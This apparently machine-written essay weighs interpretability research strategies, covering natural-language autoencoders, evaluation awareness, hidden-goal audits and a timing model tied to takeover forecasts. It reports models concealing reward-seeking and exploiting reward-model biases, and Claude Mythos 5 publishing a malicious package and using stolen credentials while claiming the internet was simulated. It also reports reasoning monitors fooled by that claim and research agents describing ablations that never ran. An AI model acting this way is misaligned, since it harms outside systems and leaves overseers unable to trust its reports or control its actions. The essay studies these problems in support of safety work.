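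To study such reasoning in Opus, the researchers asked it for an odd number after a system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, turned the edited text back into an activation and steered the model with the difference. Opus gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed what the model believed about the reward. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

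For evaluation awareness, they had no hidden fact to check the descriptions against, since nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Instead, they tried three changes that should make this belief stronger or weaker:

- They compared tests with ordinary use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% of real chats. Opus never voiced any suspicion in the destructive coding test.
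- They steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and the NLA's measure rose or fell accordingly.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic. The measure stayed the same or fell in every test, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The agreement between these results is reassuring, but the percentages depend on an arbitrary rule. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the whole response as aware if the description of any sampled token showed awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the sampling missed suspicions the model had openly written down, because they took up only a small part of a long response.

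The steering result also bears on the 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5. It is evidence that vectors of this kind reduce a model's suspicion, but it cannot show that they leave the model's caution unchanged.

Anthropic has continued to measure evaluation awareness in newer models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that the company's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked evaluation awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how the model would have behaved without that awareness. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 was an attempt to estimate this, though it may have had side effects.

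### The hidden goal again, without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that tries to please reward models, this time with an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the auditor. The agent could question the model and use various tools. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just list the model's odd habits.

Agents with an NLA but no training data succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found an NLA description of this as a known reward-model bias. SAEs could reveal that the model represented chocolate in recipes, but not that it represented this as one of many biases to exploit.

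This improves on the 2025 audit because the agent did not need to find the invented documents. But the agent still failed at least 85% of the time, and two details of the design may have helped it.

The researchers trained this NLA at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for the biases. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. People auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose. Earlier work on the model's internals therefore helped the newer tool succeed, although that work had studied the hidden goal itself rather than an easy behaviour.

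The NLA also began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the biases. Its descriptions of them could have come partly from that knowledge instead of from the activation. That doesn't matter much to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it weakens the claim that the descriptions show what the original model was processing at that moment.

Plain search worked better when agents had the right data. Agents that could search only the first stage of training data, which included the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA gave these agents no advantage. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they tended to assume the problem came from the later stages and spent their time there. An NLA did help this second group.

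### Invented explanations

An NLA can produce a convincing but wrong description. When the researchers gave Opus a short rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. An auditor can catch this kind of mistake by reading the prompt, but a statement such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader" is much harder to check.

The researchers found some useful patterns in the mistakes they could check. Claims about the general theme of a passage were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training, so more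 training of the same kind may not fix the problem.

These patterns all concern claims about the text, and nobody has shown that they also hold for claims about what a model believes or intends. Anthropic therefore looks for themes and tries to confirm them by other methods before fully trusting them.

The NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. A long agent session can easily exceed that, so researchers have to choose which parts to run it on.

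### An attack on real computer systems

Anthropic had to investigate much longer sessions after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its 2026 assessment describes four incidents, all during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside company. In each exercise, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site most Python software is installed from, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model kept writing that the internet it was using was simulated.

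At first, Anthropic took this as evidence that Mythos 5 believed it. The company later said that it should not have made such a strong claim about the model's beliefs based only on its words. The question was whether the model had made an honest mistake or had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

Most of the answer came from experiments on the transcript. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each command without the rest of the session, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise the signs, but something about the session made it dismiss them.

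They also went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without this evidence. It abandoned its original route to uploading the package only when the output included an explicit statement that the site was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

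The internal evidence was less clear. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the NLA descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Another tool, which compares an activation with the average activation before a given word, detected signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

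These results could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But in one NLA description, "a real Stripe Checkout page" had loaded, which could just mean that a payment page was working. The 19% would be more informative if we knew how often the NLA describes things as real when no such doubt is possible.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether it was causing harm, and applied the NLA to the answers in which it denied this. In 103 of 2,430 answers, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was making up a justification for continuing. As Anthropic points out, the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the descriptions may only have summarised the text.

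Anthropic considered the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and thought it only weakly suggested a mismatch between what the model wrote and what it believed. Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than the internal evidence, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But the same incident shows that relying on written reasoning is dangerous. New monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 attack when Anthropic tested them, because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

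### How much the internal methods contributed

In two of these seven cases, researchers needed internal methods to get the main result. I count a method as needed if people could not have answered the same question without it, which is a stricter test than whether the method worked.

| Case | What produced the main result | Internal method needed? | Where its internal tool was first tried |
|---|---|---|---|
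| Sonnet 4.5 and evaluation awareness | Steering | Yes | Simple changes of topic and sentiment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and shutdown | Written reasoning and a changed prompt | No | None used |
| Hidden-goal audit, 2025 | Finding the revealing training data | No | SAEs, on small language models |
| Probes for deception | Probes, on responses already known to be deceptive | No | Image classifiers |
| Persona vectors | Steering, on a trait that people could score from answers | No | Simple changes of topic and sentiment |
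| NLAs in Opus 4.6 and the repeated audit | Descriptions of activations | Yes | General text, in large models |
| Mythos 5 attack | Experiments on the transcript | No | NLAs, as above |

The count depends on the question being asked. A company that wanted to monitor every response cheaply might need a probe, and one that wanted to limit sycophancy during training might find a persona vector useful. But neither study needed the model's internals to show that the behaviour existed. Even in the two cases marked "yes", other methods might have worked. More realistic tests might have revealed Sonnet's behaviour, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that asking a model whether it was being tested might track its suspicion, though a deceptive model could lie.

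Four of the seven cases used tools that researchers had first tried on simple properties or small models. Probes date back to 2016 work on image classifiers, and early experiments with steering vectors in 2023 made the language model GPT-2 XL write more about weddings or sound more loving. The build-up approach deserves some credit for this, but less than four cases out of seven would imply, because none of these tools required researchers to explain a circuit first, and in three of the four cases researchers could have established the main result without the tools.

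Circuit research contributed more to checking explanations than to finding them. For the rigged code tool, the NLA's description suggested what had happened, and an attribution graph supported it. The researchers also tested the NLA on a rhyming couplet, because earlier circuit work had shown that a Claude model plans its rhymes in advance. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the NLA's description and steered Opus with the difference, which changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Easy behaviours helped test the new tool here, although nobody had mastered them before applying the tool to harder ones.

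### METR's review

Most of this evidence comes from companies studying their own models. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment of Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued in part that its models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities and were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody had noticed. The report listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

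Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore look for gaps in the company's reasoning, but couldn't independently check the evidence behind it, such as whether an NLA described a model's thinking accurately or whether a steering vector had side effects.

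Anthropic could also have blocked or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions. They expect METR's future work with the company to be done under different terms.

METR has also agreed to investigate the cybersecurity incidents with much wider access, including to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the attacks. This should let it check the evidence itself instead of relying on Anthropic's account.

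## How the time left before dangerous AI changes the choice

Whether researchers should study easy or hard behaviours first depends partly on timelines, which are estimates of how long it will be until AI is capable enough to be dangerous. Work on easy behaviours may take years to help anyone catch a deceptive AI, and dangerous AI may arrive sooner than that. Work on hard behaviours in current models can help straight away, but it may never produce the deep understanding that Gao hopes for.

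### A timing model

A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are round guesses. Suppose the build-up approach takes $t$ years to produce foundations, meaning methods that researchers have validated on easy behaviours and can rely on for hard ones. Foundations are worth nothing until researchers finish them, and $V$ units after that. Direct work is worth 1 unit from the start. Dangerous AI arrives at a random time with a median of $m$ years, and the risk is the same in every year until it arrives. The probability that it still hasn't arrived halves every $m$ years, so foundations are ready in time with probability $2^{-t/m}$, and their expected value is

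$$V\times 2^{-t/m}$$

Suppose foundational work takes eight years and is worth four times as much as direct work if it is finished before dangerous AI arrives. The two options then break even if the median time until dangerous AI is four years and the chance that it has not yet arrived halves every four years. Under those assumptions, the foundations have a one in four chance of being ready in time, so their expected value equals that of direct work.

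| Median time to dangerous AI | Value of foundations that take 8 years (direct work = 1) | Value if they take 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| 4 years | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 years | 2.30 | 3.03 |

In the last column, AI does enough of the research to halve the time it takes. This moves the break-even point to two years. The speedup matters most when time is short, multiplying the value of foundations by about 2.5 at a median of three years but only by 1.3 at ten.

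### The horizons that researchers have stated

An eight-year programme would fit within the ten years that Google DeepMind's team allows for its work to pay off, but it would finish too late to help if dangerous AI arrived in two to five years. The team gives extra weight to these early-arrival scenarios. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that they are the most important ones to influence, and that current systems are better stand-ins for AI that arrives soon.

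Giving extra weight to the shorter timeline can change the choice. Someone who thought medians of three and ten years equally plausible would value foundations at about 1.5, the average of 0.63 and 2.30, and would choose them over direct work. They would switch to direct work only if they counted the three-year case about three and a half times as heavily as the ten-year case. Some extra weight is reasonable because, if danger comes soon, hardly anyone except today's researchers will have had a chance to prepare for it, whereas in a slower world other people could build the foundations later.

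The team would want quick feedback even if human-level AI were twenty years away. With a median of twenty years, foundations in the timing model are worth three times as much as direct work, so the team must have a reason other than urgency. It thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, which researchers take faster when they can tell whether each one worked. In the model's terms, research without such checks has a larger $t$. But Gao also wants quick feedback, and gets it from strict tests on simple behaviours. The twenty-year argument is therefore a reason to test one's work often, but is little help in choosing which behaviours to study.

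A commenter on Gao's post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, would call a research agenda promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years, which is a slightly larger $t$. If foundations take ten years and are then worth four times as much as direct work, they break even when the median time until dangerous AI is five years, or two and a half if AI labour halves the time they take. In December 2025 the commenter thought dangerous AI was plausibly more than a few years away. The commenter also guessed that people who want to move on from ambitious work mostly doubt that its agendas are promising. Better forecasts would not settle that disagreement, because it is about whether foundations will ever be worth four times as much as direct work.

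Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an early case for urgency in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He said he would bet strongly that a reliable "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, would exist within five to ten years. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both guesses were right, the scan would come too late to check that AI when it first arrived.

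Amodei wanted to change both dates. More researchers could bring the scan forward, and controls on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to let interpretability catch up. In the timing model, when the median time left is three years, a two-year pause raises the value of eight-year foundational work from 0.63 to exactly 1. A fairly short delay can therefore change which research is worth doing, though Amodei thought a slowdown would be essentially impossible if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time.

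At the time, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Its interpretability team now plans mainly for the next 6 to 18 months, and said in December 2026 that its monitors were not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

### Recent evidence on timelines

Most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

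Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

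These results are a reason to distrust long timelines from 2024 or early 2025, but a weaker reason to shorten forecasts from late 2026, because forecasters may already have corrected their mistake. Todd did so by the end of 2025 and reports that his forecasts improved. The predictions he scored were also mostly about benchmarks, revenue and use at work, and AI can do very well on all of these before it can escape human control. Forecasters who expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now were right.

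The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has quickly moved its estimates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for when an "automated coder" would arrive had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An AI company with automated coders would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) covered a more demanding milestone, AI that does research better on its own than the best human researchers do without AI. All the group's forecasters now expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

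The main cause of that revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, someone who began an eight-year programme this April based on the group's forecasts would have had to reconsider it by November.

Paul Christiano, who heads ARC and helped invent the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, gave the starkest warning. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened a lecture series in Toronto in November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself.

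Christiano has also put numbers on the danger, and the timing model gives different answers depending on which number one uses:

- In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, he put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%. A steady 10% a year means a median of 6.6 years, and eight-year foundations are worth 1.7.
- EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his estimate for three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. That is a median of about three years, which makes foundations worth about 0.63.
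- He told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. A steady one in three means a median of 1.7 years. Foundations are then worth 0.16, or 0.79 if AI halves the time they take.

The superintelligence figure is the most relevant because researchers need their methods before anyone builds such a system, and any takeover would come later. On that figure, direct work is better even if AI helps a great deal. But Christiano did not claim that the risk would stay at one in three every year, and his estimate assumes that developers carry on at full speed. He wants them to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*: "I think they should stop that right now." A pause would leave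 more time for foundations.

### What the timing model leaves out

In the model, foundations always carry over to hard behaviours, but in reality they may never do so. If the chance that they carry over is one in two, their expected value halves and the break-even median rises from four years to eight. If the chance is one in four or less, foundations never beat direct work, however far off dangerous AI is. Methods have a mixed record of carrying over so far, so whether foundations will carry over matters at least as much as when dangerous AI arrives.

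The model also assumes that foundations are useless until they are complete. Amodei disagreed with this view of the race, because every advance makes it somewhat easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. If foundations instead gained half a unit of value each year until they reached 4, and the median time to dangerous AI were three years, they would be worth an average of 1.8 units when danger arrived. That is almost three times the figure in the table and well above the value of direct work. Even with Christiano's one-in-three figure, they would be worth about 1.2.

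If the median estimate of the time left before dangerous AI is three years, this assumption strengthens the case for foundational work about as much as raising the median to seven years would. Supporters of the build-up approach therefore have good reason to choose projects that produce useful results along the way, though so far circuit research has mainly been useful for checking other tools.

Direct work loses value too, because findings about current models go out of date. If its value halved every two years, the break-even median would fall from four years to about two and a half. That lower figure would apply to someone who studied one model and then stopped. A team that examines each new model keeps its findings current, and methods should last longer than facts about any one model.

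Early direct work can also show researchers which foundations they need. Researchers learned from work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that they needed a way to explain attention, and from later investigations that they needed better ways to check descriptions of what a model believes. Someone studying easy behaviours could work on either problem. If a year of direct work cut the time needed for foundations from eight years to six, the foundations would be ready after seven years instead of eight. Ngo's objection to planning for impact applies here, since nobody can estimate the value of a discovery they have not imagined.

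### When AI does the research

The table halves $t$ and leaves $m$ unchanged, but AI that speeds up interpretability will probably speed up AI development as well. If $t$ and $m$ both halve, $t/m$ stays the same and so does the chance that foundations are ready in time. The *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes this as two feedback loops, one in which AI helps to build more capable AI and another in which it helps people learn how to make more capable AI safe. Automation favours foundations only if it speeds up the safety loop more than the capability loop.

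*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and rely more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast came from about a week's thought and a very uncertain model. Still, METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up capabilities research, and a similar estimate for interpretability would help show whether it is keeping up.

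Interpretability may be among the easier parts of safety research to automate. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that progress is likely even on short timelines, provided a computer can verify the results. Without further advances, automation may work only on problems with well-specified objectives. Automation therefore suits easy behaviours much better than hard ones. An AI agent could propose thousands of circuits for year completion and score each automatically, but nobody can yet score thousands of explanations of why a coding agent made a false report.

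However, if AI can soon do eight years of such work in one, people who do it by hand now will gain little. They would do better to prepare the tests that AI agents will need to do this research. Behaviours with well-understood circuits could serve as practice problems, although an agent may remember the published answer instead of working it out. The commenter who was willing to wait ten years also thought current work might be useful preparation for automation.

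Another obstacle is that agents' reports can be false. In a talk for FAR.AI, a research organisation, Chenhao Tan argued that automation will not advance interpretability unless people can automate some of the evaluation too. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* presents Tan's system for evaluating automated research, which checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings extend to new cases. The evaluating agents sometimes report an ablation that the code shows did not take place, and researchers lack good tools for checking these agents.

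This is almost the same fault as reporting tests that never ran. So people who want AI to master easy behaviours for them first need to make progress on at least one hard behaviour, or find a way to check the agent's work without trusting its report.

Fazl Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (2026), proposes keeping people involved. A doctor who doubted an AI's diagnosis could ask an interpretability agent what led to it, spot a mistaken assumption, and have the agent correct the model. Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps the expert notice an error. This is a sensible test in medicine, where the doctor knows something about the patient that the AI does not. It is harder to apply to deception, because nobody has comparable independent knowledge of what a model intends. Researchers have also not yet built this system, so the proposal is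 no reason to assume a smaller $t$ today.

### Waiting until a behaviour is clear

Researchers can also put off studying a hard behaviour until models show it more clearly. Google DeepMind's team usually recommends this when the available proxy tasks are very limited, as with models that reason in vectors instead of words. Waiting would have been sensible for evaluation awareness, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a much better subject than anything researchers could have built before 2025.

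In the timing model, the risk of waiting a year is the chance that dangerous AI arrives during that year. If the median time to arrival is ten years, that chance is 7%, and later work has to be only 7% more valuable to justify the wait. It has to be 26% more valuable with a median of three years, and 50% more valuable with Christiano's one-in-three chance. A much better example of the behaviour could easily justify waiting even then, but a researcher cannot count on one appearing within the year.

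Waiting for a clear example is riskier for deception than for evaluation awareness. People noticed evaluation awareness because models often wrote down their suspicion that they were in a test. A model that deceives people well gives them no clear example, and the first unmistakable case could be a disaster. Researchers can avoid some of the wait by training models to have the behaviour, as Anthropic did when it trained a model to have a hidden goal, though the result may differ from the natural version. They can also collect transcripts and build monitors in advance, so that they are ready to study a new behaviour when it appears. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that the first people to investigate a new phenomenon properly often make the easiest discoveries.

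### The next researcher and the whole field

So far the timing model has treated the choice as all or nothing, which makes sense for one person choosing a project. A field can do both, and it usually should, because each extra researcher on the same problem tends to add less than the one before. Suppose an approach needs four times as many people to achieve twice as much. If $k$ is the value of foundations from the table, the best share of the field to put on them is

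$$\frac{k^2}{1+k^2},\qquad k=V\times 2^{-t/m}$$

If foundations take eight years, the share of the field that should work on them is 28% when the median estimate of the time left before dangerous AI is three years, 50% when it is four and 84% when it is ten. So even when direct work is the better choice for one person, more than a quarter of the field should work on foundations. Using Christiano's figure of one in three, the share falls to about 2%, but it rises to 38% if AI also halves the time that foundations take.

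The next researcher should choose whichever approach has too few people. If 28% of the field should be working on foundations and half of it is, the next researcher should choose direct work, and so should each one after that until the share falls to 28%. If everyone followed the advice to choose direct work, nobody would be left working on foundations. Google DeepMind's team can therefore consistently tell the next researcher to be more pragmatic while wanting some of the field to continue with ambitious work.

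Its advice rested on the team's guess that most of the field favoured curiosity-driven basic science in December 2025. Since then, Anthropic's interpretability team has also turned towards immediate safety work. That may have left too few people working on foundations, or short timelines may have reduced the number needed by just as much. Nobody can tell which without a count of who is working on what.

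People disagree less about how to divide the effort than about the goal. The commenter under Gao's post who called complete understanding unattainable still likes most of the ambitious agendas and wants the field to pursue them alongside other work, partly because they are more likely to apply to future systems that are very different from today's. Another commenter was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, as long as both publish their findings.

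The best division also depends on what work each researcher can do. Amodei thought interpretability suited academics and independent researchers because much of it resembles basic science and doesn't need huge amounts of computation. Members of Lindsey's team can examine new Claude models before almost anyone else, so when one of them spends an hour on GPT-2 Small, the field loses an hour of work on those models that few others could do. A student without that access gives up much less by choosing an easy behaviour.
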